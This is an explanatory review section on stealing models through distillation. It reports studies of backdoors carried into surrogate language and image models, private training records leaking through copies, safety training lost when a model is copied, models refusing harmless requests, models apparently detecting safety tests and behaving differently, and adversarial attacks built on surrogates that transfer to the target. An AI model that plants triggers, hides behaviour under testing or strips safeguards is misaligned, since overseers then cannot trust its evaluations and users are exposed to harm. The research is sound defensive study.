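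Another approach uses a trigger that ordinary data already contain, so that q is never zero. *INK* (2023) used the variance of an image, which every photograph has. The backdoor's success rate stayed above 98% after distillation, compared with an average of 1.4% for existing methods. Lee and colleagues searched for patterns that many natural photographs share, and relabelled the photographs that had them before training the target. In the surrogates, their two versions of the backdoor succeeded on 95% to 99% of triggered images. They still worked when the copier queried the target with a different collection of photographs, but failed completely when the queries left out the class that the trigger was meant to produce. When the researchers gave true labels more influence by lowering the weight on the target's probabilities from 0.7 to 0.5, one version's success rate fell from 95% to 53%,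 while the other's fell only from 99% to 95%.

For language models, De Muri and colleagues built triggers from three words that are common separately but rarely appear together. The full trigger almost never occurs in the copier's queries, so the target's answers look normal. But each word alone slightly raises the target's probability of the planted behaviour, and a surrogate that matches those probabilities learns the association. When the researchers put back more of the instructions that contained at least one of the words, the planted behaviour transferred more strongly.

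The tests covered two behaviours: complying with harmful requests and replying in French. The table shows how often each surrogate displayed the behaviour, in per cent.

| Target and surrogate | Harmful, with trigger | Harmful, without | French, with trigger | French, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3 | 45.3 | 49.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3 | 5.1 | 62.8 | 1.9 |
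| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7 | 21.1 | 68.6 | 3.3 |

The French backdoor clearly transferred, even from Llama to Mistral. The results for harmful requests are less clear. The Mistral surrogate complied just as often without the trigger as with it, so it had become less safe in general and had not acquired a working backdoor.

### Text or probabilities?

All of De Muri and colleagues' surrogates learned from probabilities, which closed services do not usually reveal for a whole answer. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared learning from probabilities with learning from plain text. The targets refused nearly every request that contained a trigger. Surrogates that learned only from the target's text refused 0% to 5.5% of these requests, about the same as their base models. When surrogates learned from probabilities and the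 trigger was made of common words, the rate reached 69.0% for a Qwen surrogate and 85.5% for a Gemma one. Smaller surrogates of the same targets refused 19.0% and 56.5% of triggered requests.

Rare triggers also partly transferred when the surrogate learned from probabilities, at rates of 41.5% to 46.0% in the larger Gemma surrogate. This conflicts with De Muri and colleagues' results, and the reason is unclear. Every safety-trained model already refuses some requests, so refusal may be easier to trigger than harmful compliance. Most of Mansurov and colleagues' figures also come from a single training run.

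Measured transfer also depends on how refusals are counted. Mansurov and colleagues had a language model judge whether each answer was a refusal. When they counted only answers that contained the planted sentence word for word, every surrogate scored 0%, because the surrogates had learned to refuse with different wording. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, counted only the exact planted refusal and found essentially no transfer of a rare trigger in Qwen, Llama or Gemma when the queries did not contain it, but they might have missed paraphrased refusals.

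### When the queries contain the trigger

Someone who copies a model using queries gathered from the web may collect some that an attacker has written. Sumit and colleagues studied this case with a meaningless two-letter trigger for refusals. They measured selectivity, which is how often the trigger produces a refusal minus how often six other meaningless strings do. In one Qwen setting, the targets refused 96% of requests with the trigger and 51% with another string, a selectivity of 0.45. Their surrogates refused 16% and 19%, so they still refused more than usual, but the trigger no longer produced more refusals than another string.

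That trigger appeared at random places in the request. When it always came at the end, the results for Qwen depended heavily on the number of triggered queries. The surrogates' selectivity was 0.008 with 60 triggered queries out of 3,000 and 0.513 with 150, while increasing the number to 300 added almost nothing. Unlike the backdoor in Mansurov and colleagues' study, this one also passed through text. Qwen surrogates trained only on the target's written answers reached a selectivity of 0.398, because the answers to the triggered queries now contained the refusal.

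But a surrogate can also learn such a backdoor without a backdoored target. Sumit and colleagues trained controls on the same queries with human-written answers, adding the planted refusal wherever the trigger appeared. Llama controls reached a selectivity of 0.886, compared with 0.910 for surrogates of the backdoored target. For Gemma, the figures were 0.771 and 0.805. Only the Qwen controls, the smallest models, failed to learn the backdoor. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a related attack on image models. The attacker alters images so that a clean target mislabels them, and the surrogate learns a backdoor from the wrong labels.

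The surrogate's backdoor can also differ from the target's. Gemma targets trained with the trigger at the end of a request still responded in 44% to 89% of cases when it came in the middle. Their surrogates responded in 85% to 88% of cases when the trigger came at the end, but in only 10% to 14% when it came in the middle. A test that tried only the middle could have easily missed the surrogates' backdoors.

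### Private training records

A private record in a target's training data can affect the target's answers even if the target never outputs the record. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on records of patients with a certain disease, confirming that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

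Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, tested whether this works on a surrogate that never saw the record. The attacker first trains many imitation targets, half with the record and half without, and then trains a surrogate from each. For every surrogate, the attacker notes the score s that it gives to the record's correct label, and fits one bell curve to the scores from each half. For the surrogate under attack, the attacker then calculates

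p_in(s)/p_out(s),

where p_in and p_out are the heights of the two curves at s. Suppose the scores average 6 with the record and 4 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 5.8 is then about five times as likely if the record was in the training data.

Extraction reduced the average risk, but many records in every data set were almost as exposed through the surrogate as through the target. For 5% of the records, attack accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 photographs, less than 5 points on Purchase100 shopping records, and less than 4 points on Texas100 hospital records. A small language model trained on Wikipedia articles showed the same pattern. Records that were easier to identify through the target also tended to be easier to identify through the surrogate.

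To find out how the information reached the surrogate, Jagielski and colleagues ran their attack on the target's answers to the copier's queries, without using the surrogate. In one case, they used the answers to ten pictures to tell whether a different picture, a photograph of a red parrot, had been in the target's training data. They were right 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Only two of the ten pictures showed birds. Most of the others had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had made the target slightly more likely to label them as birds.

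The choice of queries therefore affects how much private data leaks. The risk increased when the queries included near-duplicates of the private records. It also increased with queries from CIFAR-100, whose classes do not overlap with the target's, because the target's predictions on them were less confident and its probabilities carried more information. Training the surrogate at a lower temperature, which makes the target's probabilities more like hard labels, gave some protection. At the same low rate of false alarms, the attack identified about a quarter as many records at a temperature of 0.1 as at 4.

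The attack makes strong assumptions, because the attacker needs the candidate records, similar data for training the imitation targets, and the copier's queries. A copier already has the queries but can usually attack the target directly, and a surrogate cannot reveal more about the target's training data than the target does. The main advantage of attacking the surrogate is that the target's owner cannot see or limit the queries. If the copier publishes the surrogate, anyone else can query it too.

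There is less evidence for larger language models. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) found that attacks were about equally accurate on targets and surrogates overall, but that surrogates protected records in the training data less well than the targets did. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied a method in which the surrogate writes its own text and learns from the target's probabilities for it, while the target has access to extra, possibly private, records. The surrogate's new text revealed which records the target had used, even when its scores on fixed reference answers revealed little. However, these records were supplied during distillation and were not the target's original training data.

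Mansurov and colleagues' study includes a test closer to ordinary extraction. They fine-tuned a Qwen target on a set of difficult science questions, then trained a smaller surrogate on the target's written answers to unrelated prompts. The surrogate scored 31.3% on the science questions, compared with 26.3% for a surrogate of a target that had not been fine-tuned on them. Something the target had learned from the questions passed to the surrogate, but the gap is small and comes from single runs. It could reflect better exam technique as much as memorised answers.

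## Are the target's safeguards inherited as well as its flaws?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and some train image classifiers to resist adversarial examples. Many also add separate filters to check requests and answers. A surrogate can copy the target's skills and everyday flaws without acquiring these protections, mainly because ordinary queries rarely trigger them, as with backdoors.

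### Why safeguards are easy to lose

A surrogate can lose the target's refusals with almost no effect on its fidelity. Suppose a target refuses every harmful request, and one in 1,000 of the copier's queries is harmful. A surrogate that matched the target on all the harmless queries but complied with all the harmful ones would still have a fidelity of 99.9%. Skills, by contrast, show in almost every answer, as do many biases and some good traits. This is why the surrogates in Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's study picked up part of their targets' fairness.

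Copying a model's answers does not reproduce its filter, which is a separate program. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), distinguishes such system-level safeguards from model-level ones, which are part of the model. A filter can still affect the copy if it replaces a harmful answer with a refusal, because the copier may then train on that refusal.

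The surrogate's base model often has safety training, and imitation can weaken it. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to imitate larger models from the same families. All the models already had safety training. The training data were ordinary instructions with reference answers, and the loss gave equal weight to the reference answers and the target's probabilities. A control learned from the reference answers alone. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests on which each model failed in two safety tests.

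| Model and test | Before training | Control | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.72 | 28.71 | 30.86 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.18 | 22.50 | 39.75 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.04 | 53.18 | 51.36 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.56 | 13.25 | 19.56 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.29 | 41.67 | 40.99 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.69 | 31.94 | 30.81 |

Every surrogate became less safe, although the loss was at most about 8 points on two other tests. For Qwen, and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, the control lost as much safety as the surrogate did. In those cases, the cause was probably further training on harmless text, regardless of who wrote it. For Llama on HarmBench, learning from the target made the loss considerably larger.

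The models in the table were trained on prompts in a chat format, where special markers separate the user's message from the assistant's reply. Without the markers, the loss of safety was smaller and in several tests almost disappeared. When Budathoki and colleagues gave the target and surrogate different formats, no failure rate rose by more than 2.3 points. They attribute the loss of safety mainly to the surrogate's format, but that conclusion looks too strong, since the large losses occurred only when both models used the same format.

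Developers could easily miss a loss of safeguards. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of distilled models focus on whether skills transfer and do not check safety traits.

### A medical model copied from harmless answers

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) tested what happens when someone copies a model by asking it only harmless questions. They sent 48,000 questions from public medical data sets to Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and used LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA-3 8B on 25,000 of the answers. They reported a cost of about $12.

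They then tested the target, the surrogate and the original LLaMA model on 50 harmful medical requests they had written and 5,000 more that a language model had generated. They used a safety classifier to judge the answers.

| | Target | Surrogate | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 50 handwritten requests | 66% | 86% | 46% |
| Unsafe answers, 5,000 generated requests | 48.88% | 65.28% | 47.66% |
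| Answered instead of refusing, handwritten requests | 14% | 94% | 78% |

Jahan and Sun conclude that medical skill transfers but safety does not. Their evidence that the surrogate became less safe is much stronger than their evidence that it became a good copy. On harmless medical questions, the surrogate scored 0.42 for similarity in meaning to the target, lower than the 0.50 the base model scored without any imitation training. Another measure rose slightly, from 0.32 to 0.35. In their discussion, they cite a similarity of 0.54 to the target, but that figure compares the surrogate with its own base model. None of these measures shows whether the medical answers were correct.

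The target itself gave unsafe answers to 33 of the handwritten requests, about two-thirds of them, so the surrogate may have inherited some of its unsafe behaviour. The surrogate gave 43 unsafe answers, and the classifier's verdicts on the two models differed for only ten requests, so the surrogate must have failed on every request that the target failed on, plus ten others. If the two models' failures were unrelated, this would happen only about once in 5,000 times, which supports inheritance. However, some requests are probably harder for any model to handle safely, which could also explain some of the overlap.

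But inheritance cannot be the whole explanation. On the generated requests, the target was hardly less safe than the base model, yet the surrogate's rate of unsafe answers was 17.6 points above the base model's. The likelier cause there is damage to the base model's own safety training. More training also seems to make the surrogate less safe. A surrogate trained on 5,000 answers was unsafe on 76% of the handwritten requests, and one trained on 10,000 was unsafe on 86%. A control trained on harmless medical answers from another source would show how much of the damage was specific to Meditron's answers.

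The target refused 86% of the handwritten requests, but 66% of its responses counted as unsafe. At least 52% of its responses must therefore have counted as both refusals and unsafe, which suggests that at least one of the two measures is unreliable.

### Robust image classifiers

Researchers have spent longer studying whether image classifiers inherit protection. The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly alters the training images to fool the model and trains it to label them correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly when an attacker may alter them within a fixed limit.

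A surrogate can match a robust target on every ordinary image and still lack its robustness. Suppose a target classifies an input by the sign of x₁, and x₂ is zero in all of the copier's queries. A surrogate that uses the sign of x₁ + 5x₂ gives the same answers to those queries. If an attacker can change each feature of the input (0.4, 0) by up to 0.1, the target's score stays between 0.3 and 0.5, but the surrogate's can fall to 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.2, which changes its answer. As with the postcode in the lending example, the queries don't constrain the surrogate's weight on x₂.

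Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, tested how much of a target's robustness its surrogates inherit in practice. They first copied an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. It had 94.75% accuracy on unaltered images but 0% robust accuracy, and its surrogates also had 0% robust accuracy. They then copied adversarially trained targets, using a much smaller network, MobileNetV2, as the surrogate. Some surrogates trained only on unaltered images inherited most of the target's robustness, while others inherited almost none.

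To make the transfer more reliable, Goldblum and colleagues changed the training. For each image x, they searched for the small alteration δ that most increased the surrogate's error, limiting the change in each colour value to 8 steps on a scale of 255. They then trained the surrogate to reduce

L(g(x + δ), f(x)),

so that its answer to the altered image matched the target's answer to the original one. This needs no extra queries, because the copier can store f(x) in advance. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

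| Images | Target | Target's score | Surrogate, ordinary imitation | Surrogate, changed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 44.46 | 38.21 | 50.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, TRADES | 56.61 | 21.69 | 50.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 28.36 | 1.30 | 27.64 |

Ordinary imitation of another WideResNet target, which had a robust accuracy of 45.75% on CIFAR-10, produced a surrogate with a robust accuracy of only 5.46%. On unaltered images, that surrogate was more accurate than its target, at 92.49% against 84.41%. Training with true labels led to a similar trade-off for the ResNet-18 surrogate. Giving them 5% of the weight in the loss cut its robust accuracy from 38.21% to 9.65% and raised its accuracy on unaltered images from 76.86% to 91.58%. A copier who judges a surrogate by its accuracy on unaltered images could therefore lose robustness without noticing.

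Much of the robustness under the changed training comes from the altered images rather than the target. The surrogate still reached 44.61% with an ordinary, non-robust ResNet-18 as the target. MobileNetV2 reached 46.90% through adversarial training on true labels, with no target. Compared with these two results, the robust ResNet-18 target added between 3 and 6 points.

Later studies found that a more robust target does not reliably produce a more robust surrogate, even with adversarial distillation. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025), some of the most robust targets produced surrogates with poor robustness, and the difference in capacity between the models did not fully explain why.

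Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to images that a small network cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 models of each design and found 8,979 training images that all 60 copies of a small MobileNet got wrong, compared with 1,559 for a much larger network. A large target may be confident about an image that the surrogate cannot learn. Training then keeps pushing the surrogate towards the same confidence, which it can reach only by memorising noise, and this makes it less robust on new images. If the target instead gives two labels equal probability, a surrogate that does the same already has the lowest possible loss, so training does not push it to memorise noise. Lee and Chung proved this for a simplified two-layer network and found the same pattern in experiments with photographs.

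### Can a surrogate learn to refuse?

A copier who wants the target's refusals can send it harmful requests and train on the replies. This should work, since Naseh and colleagues needed only ten to thirty censored answers to make a surrogate censor new questions about Taiwan. Earlier, *Lion* (2023) reported that a surrogate with no training on human feedback learned to avoid undesired behaviour by imitating ChatGPT.

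A surrogate can also inherit its target's excessive caution. In a safety experiment in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a Gemma target initially refused 32% of harmless requests and the surrogate refused 10%, so matching the target would have made the surrogate refuse more. After the researchers changed the prompt format, the target refused 12% and the surrogate 19.5%.

*SafeSteer* (2026) reports a way to avoid this problem. The researchers altered the target's activations to make it refuse any request, and it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The surrogate learned safer behaviour from this target without starting to refuse harmless instructions. But the method requires control over the target's activations, which someone copying a closed service does not have.

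A method closer to extraction gave a worse result. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned open models on its refusals. The aim was to make the models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The fine-tuning made the models less safe instead, so collecting many refusals does not guarantee a safe surrogate. The test prompts came from a different collection, so the surrogates may have learned to refuse the kinds of request they had seen while their earlier safety training weakened for other kinds.

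It may also expose the copier. Jahan and Sun suggest that services flag users whose queries match known categories of harmful request.

### Are illicitly distilled models less safe?

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards" that American companies build into their systems. *Adversarial Distillation*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, similarly says that models distilled for their coding skill learn "little, if any" of the original's safety training. Neither document reports a safety test. A White House memo instead alleges that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols", according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Deliberate removal would require a further decision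 by the copier, but safeguards can also fail to transfer unintentionally.

Anthropic says that the campaigns it detected targeted reasoning, tool use and coding. Most queries on these subjects would produce no refusals, so its claim is plausible for copying alone. But a company that trains a model on Claude's answers can also add its own safety training, so only tests of the finished model can show whether it has safeguards.

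CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, in July 2026. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that Z.ai is one of six Chinese companies that US agencies accuse of distilling American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when the testers used a publicly known jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working software exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

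These results show that GLM-5.2 has some safeguards, but the comparison with American models partly reflects filters that no surrogate could have inherited by imitation. CAISI tested the American models with these system-level safeguards switched on, whereas it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on CAISI's own servers.

Models from other accused companies vary widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. In 2025, NIST found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. The research group Neo Research later found that a well-known, three-year-old jailbreak worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, which describes this work, also reports that models can recognise a test and change their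 behaviour, so good results may overstate how safe they are in ordinary use.

None of these tests isolates the effect of distillation. A finished model's refusals depend on its base model, any copied answers and the developer's own safety training. To isolate the effect of the copied answers, testers would need a version of the same model trained without them, which only the developer could provide. Refusals vary among the accused companies' models, which suggests that each company's own safety training matters a good deal. CAISI notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its refusals, whether or not the model inherited them.

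## Why do attacks built on a surrogate also fool the target, and how often?

An attacker can develop adversarial examples on a surrogate before trying them on the target. If an example fools the target too, the attack has transferred. Attacks also transfer between independent models, so some of the success that researchers report for extracted surrogates would have happened without extraction.

### The gradient argument

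Let ℓ(x) be the target's loss on an input x with its correct label. Let g be the gradient of that loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each feature changes. For a small change δ,

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · g.

An attacker with full access to the target gets the largest increase from a step of length e by moving along g, which raises the loss by e|g|. An attacker who has only a surrogate moves along the surrogate's gradient h instead, so that δ = eh/|h|. The target's loss then rises by about

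e(h · g)/|h| = e|g| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is therefore the share of the full-access increase that transfers. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If it is negative, the attack pushes the target towards the right answer. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this result and tested it on several kinds of classifier.

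Suppose the target is linear, its gradient has length 1, and an input has a margin of 0.5, meaning that its score must fall by 0.5 before the label changes. An attacker with full access to the target needs a step of 0.5. An attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient needs a step of 0.5/cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. That step is 0.625 at a cosine of 0.8 and 5 at a cosine of 0.1. To see the first case in coordinates, let the target's score be x₁ and let the input be (0.5, 0). If the surrogate's gradient points along (0.8, 0.6), a step of 0.625 against it leads to (0, −0.375), which is on the target's boundary. The step is longer than 0.5 because part of it changes x₂, which does not affect the target's score.

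Even a cosine of 0.1 is much better than chance when inputs have many features. In a picture with 784 pixels, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√784, or 0.036, with the target's gradient. An attacker moving in a random direction would need a step of about 14, which is why random noise rarely fools a classifier.

Extraction helps an attacker by raising the cosine. The lending model has a weight of 2 on income and −1.5 on the postcode. A surrogate that never saw the postcode in its queries, and started with no weight on it, has weights of 2 and 0. Its cosine with the target is (2 × 2)/(2.5 × 2) = 0.8. A surrogate that recovered both weights has a cosine of 1. (The postcode is really a yes-or-no feature, so this only illustrates the geometry.)

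A surrogate that agrees with its target on every query can still have a gradient poorly aligned with the target's. In the earlier example of lost robustness, the cosine between the gradients of the target (x₁) and the surrogate (x₁ + 5x₂) is 1/√26, or about 0.2. Fidelity on ordinary inputs is therefore an imperfect guide to how well attacks will transfer.

The rate of transfer also depends on how large a change the attacker may make. Suppose the margins of a target's inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the attacker may change each input by up to 0.5. An attacker with full access to the target fools it on 50% of the inputs, one using a surrogate with a cosine of 0.8 fools it on 40%, and one using a surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 fools it on 5%. If the limit is raised to 5, the attacker can reach 50% even with the surrogate whose cosine is 0.1. Transfer rates are therefore hard to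 compare between studies that allowed changes of different sizes.

The calculation assumes that the gradient is constant along the step. This is true of linear models but only roughly so of neural networks, whose loss can rise to a peak and fall again within a short distance.

### What independent models have in common

Demontis and colleagues studied attackers who could not query the target. In one experiment, they trained targets to tell handwritten 8s from 9s on 5,900 images and trained surrogates on 5,900 different images with their true labels, so any transfer had to come from the similarity of the tasks and data. Attacks transferred between many kinds of classifier, including linear models, neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees). They transferred about as well when the surrogate was trained on only a fifth of its images.

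The gradient formula separates two causes of transfer, and the experiments supported both. The first is the size of the target's gradient, |g|. Among models of the same type, those with stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, had smaller gradients and resisted attacks better. The second is the cosine. Attacks transferred better between models with better-aligned gradients, relative to attacks made with full access. An attacker cannot measure the cosine without access to the target, but can try to raise it.

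Transfer also depends on the surrogate's complexity, which the formula does not include. A complex surrogate's loss has many small peaks that depend on the particular examples in its training data. An attack that climbs one of these peaks may fail on a target that lacks it. Simpler surrogates have smoother losses, and attacks built on them transferred better on average, although they required larger changes to the images.

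Random forests show how the type of target matters. One tree labelled an image an 8 if a certain pixel's value was above 0.002, so an attack that raised the pixel from 0 to 0.028 changed the label. Forests were easy to fool when the attacker could alter every pixel slightly. They were much harder to fool in a second experiment, which tested Android malware detection, because each attack could alter only a few features and was unlikely to affect every tree.

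*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) explains why separately trained models have aligned gradients. Let the label y be +1 or −1. A feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if it stays positive on average after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. Many features are useful but not robust.

Suppose a measure of ear shape is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a measure of tint is +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs. Either measure predicts the animal perfectly. If an attacker shifts each measure by 0.2 toward the other animal, ear shape still predicts the right animal, but tint predicts the wrong one. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a model from using tint. Two models trained on similar photographs are likely to learn the same easily reversed features, and an attack on those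 features fools both.

To show that brittle features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph slightly so that an ordinary classifier would see a different class, then relabelled the photograph with that class. The new labels look wrong to a human, but a network trained on these photographs was accurate on the original test images with their true labels. In another experiment, they removed most of the features that a robust classifier did not use, and ordinary training on the resulting images produced a fairly robust network. They do not claim that brittle features explain every adversarial example.

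The relabelling experiment is close to extraction, because the new labels are the original classifier's answers for the altered photographs. It suggests that hard labels alone can pass brittle features to a surrogate. On this account, extraction should also increase transfer beyond the level found between independently trained models, because a surrogate learns features that predict the target's answers, including any peculiar to that target, instead of features that predict the true label.

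In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how many of the directions that fool one model also fool another. For each image of a digit, they looked for mutually perpendicular directions in which a change of fixed length would fool a small network. They found 44 on average, about 25 of which also fooled a deeper network. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, shared far fewer directions. The first had about 15, and only about two transferred.

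The cosine limits the number of directions. If several directions are at right angles to each other, the squares of their cosines with any one gradient add up to at most 1. So if k directions each have a cosine of at least α, k is at most 1/α². For 25 directions, α can be no more than 0.2. A model can therefore have many separate weak directions only if the allowed step is much longer than the shortest successful one.

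Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries. When they moved from an image in an adversarial direction, they reached one network's boundary after 1.64 units on average. A second network's boundary was only 0.32 units from the first, or 0.63 if the second network had been adversarially trained. The attack could move an image up to 5 units, more than enough to cross both boundaries. The boundaries were also close together in directions unrelated to an attack.

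However, attacks do not always transfer between vulnerable models. In the same study, a linear model and a quadratic one both learned to tell 3s from 7s with more than 98% accuracy, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. The researchers then changed two central pixels so that they had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. The quadratic model learned to rely on this pattern because it could multiply the two values, but the linear model could not detect it. Both models remained easy to fool, but attacks on one no longer fooled the other.

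Extraction could remove this protection if the surrogate is a suitable type and the queries include the pattern. Tramèr and colleagues note that an attacker with a close enough copy can attack any target that is vulnerable to an attacker with full access to it.

### How much does extraction add?

To measure how much extraction helps an attack fool the target, researchers have to compare attacks built on a surrogate with attacks built on an independent model. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) makes this comparison for commercial translation services.

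Researchers sent about 4.5 million English sentences to Google, Bing and Systran and trained a surrogate on each service's German translations. They estimated the data could cost as little as $10. The surrogates came within 0.6 points of the services on BLEU, a 100-point scale that scores a translation by its overlap with a reference translation. The researchers built two kinds of attack on the surrogates. One altered a few words of a sentence to replace a word in the translation with its opposite, and the other produced gibberish that the service would translate into a meaningful sentence. The table shows what percentage of the attacks that worked on the surrogate also worked on the real service in April 2020.

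| Service | Reversed word | Meaningful translation of gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 22.0 | 17.5 |
| Bing | 12.0 | 14.5 |
| Systran | 23.0 | 11.0 |

These rates leave out attacks that failed on the surrogate. For Google, attackers could reverse a word on the surrogate for 87.5% of the sentences, so the attack succeeded on the service for about 19% of all sentences tried. Some of the errors could have been serious. In one case, changing one word made a service translate a dangerously high temperature as 22°C.

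The control was a model of the same design, trained on the same English sentences paired with human translations. Attacks built on it fooled Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks built on the surrogate. In a local test, where the researchers trained the target themselves, attacks transferred from a surrogate 38% of the time. The rate was 11.5% between two models trained on separate halves of the data. Extraction therefore accounted for about half of the successful attacks on Google and up to 70% in the local test. Owners can also use adversarial examples as fingerprints because of this gap between copies and independent models.

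Earlier work on image classifiers reported higher success rates but had no such control. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained surrogates on hard labels from models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. Attacks built on the surrogates fooled the hosted models 84.24%, 96.19% and 88.94% of the time, respectively. The surrogates for Amazon and Google were simple logistic regressions, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that each of those two attacks needed labels for only 800 inputs.

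Papernot and colleagues had trained the targets in their own accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service they used was meant for customers' own data, whereas Google had trained its ready-made Cloud Vision on its own large collection. The results show that an attacker can fool a hosted model without knowing its design or training data, but they provide little evidence about the large image models that the companies built for themselves. The studies by Demontis and colleagues and by Tramèr and colleagues also suggest that independent surrogates would have achieved some of this success on simple tasks.

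*Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) tested text classifiers built on BERT, a pretrained language model that anyone can download. Some targets classified reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and others sorted news and blog posts by topic. The surrogates learned from the probabilities that the targets gave for other texts, at an estimated cost of as little as $7.10 per target. The attacks misspelled words that mattered for the classification.

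When the surrogates were extracted with as many queries as the target had training examples, attacks that used the surrogate's gradients fooled the targets 35.5% to 64.9% of the time. They succeeded 1.2 to 1.9 times as often as the best of three attacks that did not use gradients. This comparison shows that access to a surrogate's gradients helps, but it does not isolate the effect of extraction, because the other attacks also appear to have been built on the extracted surrogates. The targets and surrogates may also share weaknesses because they started from the same public BERT model.

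Using five times as many queries raised the success rate on three of the four tasks. For blog posts, it rose from 64.9% to 76.5%. On the fourth task, which used Trustpilot reviews, it fell slightly. The surrogate for that task had almost matched the target's accuracy with the smaller number of queries, so more queries could not improve it much.

The attacks succeeded less often when the target and surrogate differed in size, even though the surrogates were almost equally accurate. The figures below are for news articles.

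| Target | Surrogate | Surrogate's accuracy | Attacks that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |

Papernot and colleagues had found that the design of the surrogate made relatively little difference. The two studies used tasks, models and attacks that were too different to tell why their results differ. One possibility is that simple image tasks lead different networks to similar decision boundaries, while BERT models of different sizes start from different pretrained weights and so have less in common.

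Demontis and colleagues advise choosing simple surrogates, but that advice applies to attackers who cannot query the target. Results from He and colleagues show that when the copier can imitate a large BERT model, a surrogate of the same size works better than a smaller one.

Imitation can also smooth a surrogate's loss, which makes its contribution to transfer harder to measure. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023) briefly trained image classifiers to match the probabilities of a separate model. Attacks built on the classifiers then transferred better to other targets, although the classifiers had not learned from those targets. Learning from soft labels had smoothed the classifiers' losses, and the average size of the gradient on ordinary photographs fell by 43% for one network and by about half for another.

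Some of an extracted surrogate's advantage may therefore come from imitating any model, not the target in particular. A fairer control would imitate a different model, but Wallace and colleagues' control learned from human translations, which are less regular than a machine's and so harder to learn. The difference between 8.8% and 17.5% for Google may include some of this general benefit of imitation as well as the effect of the surrogate's resemblance to Google's system.

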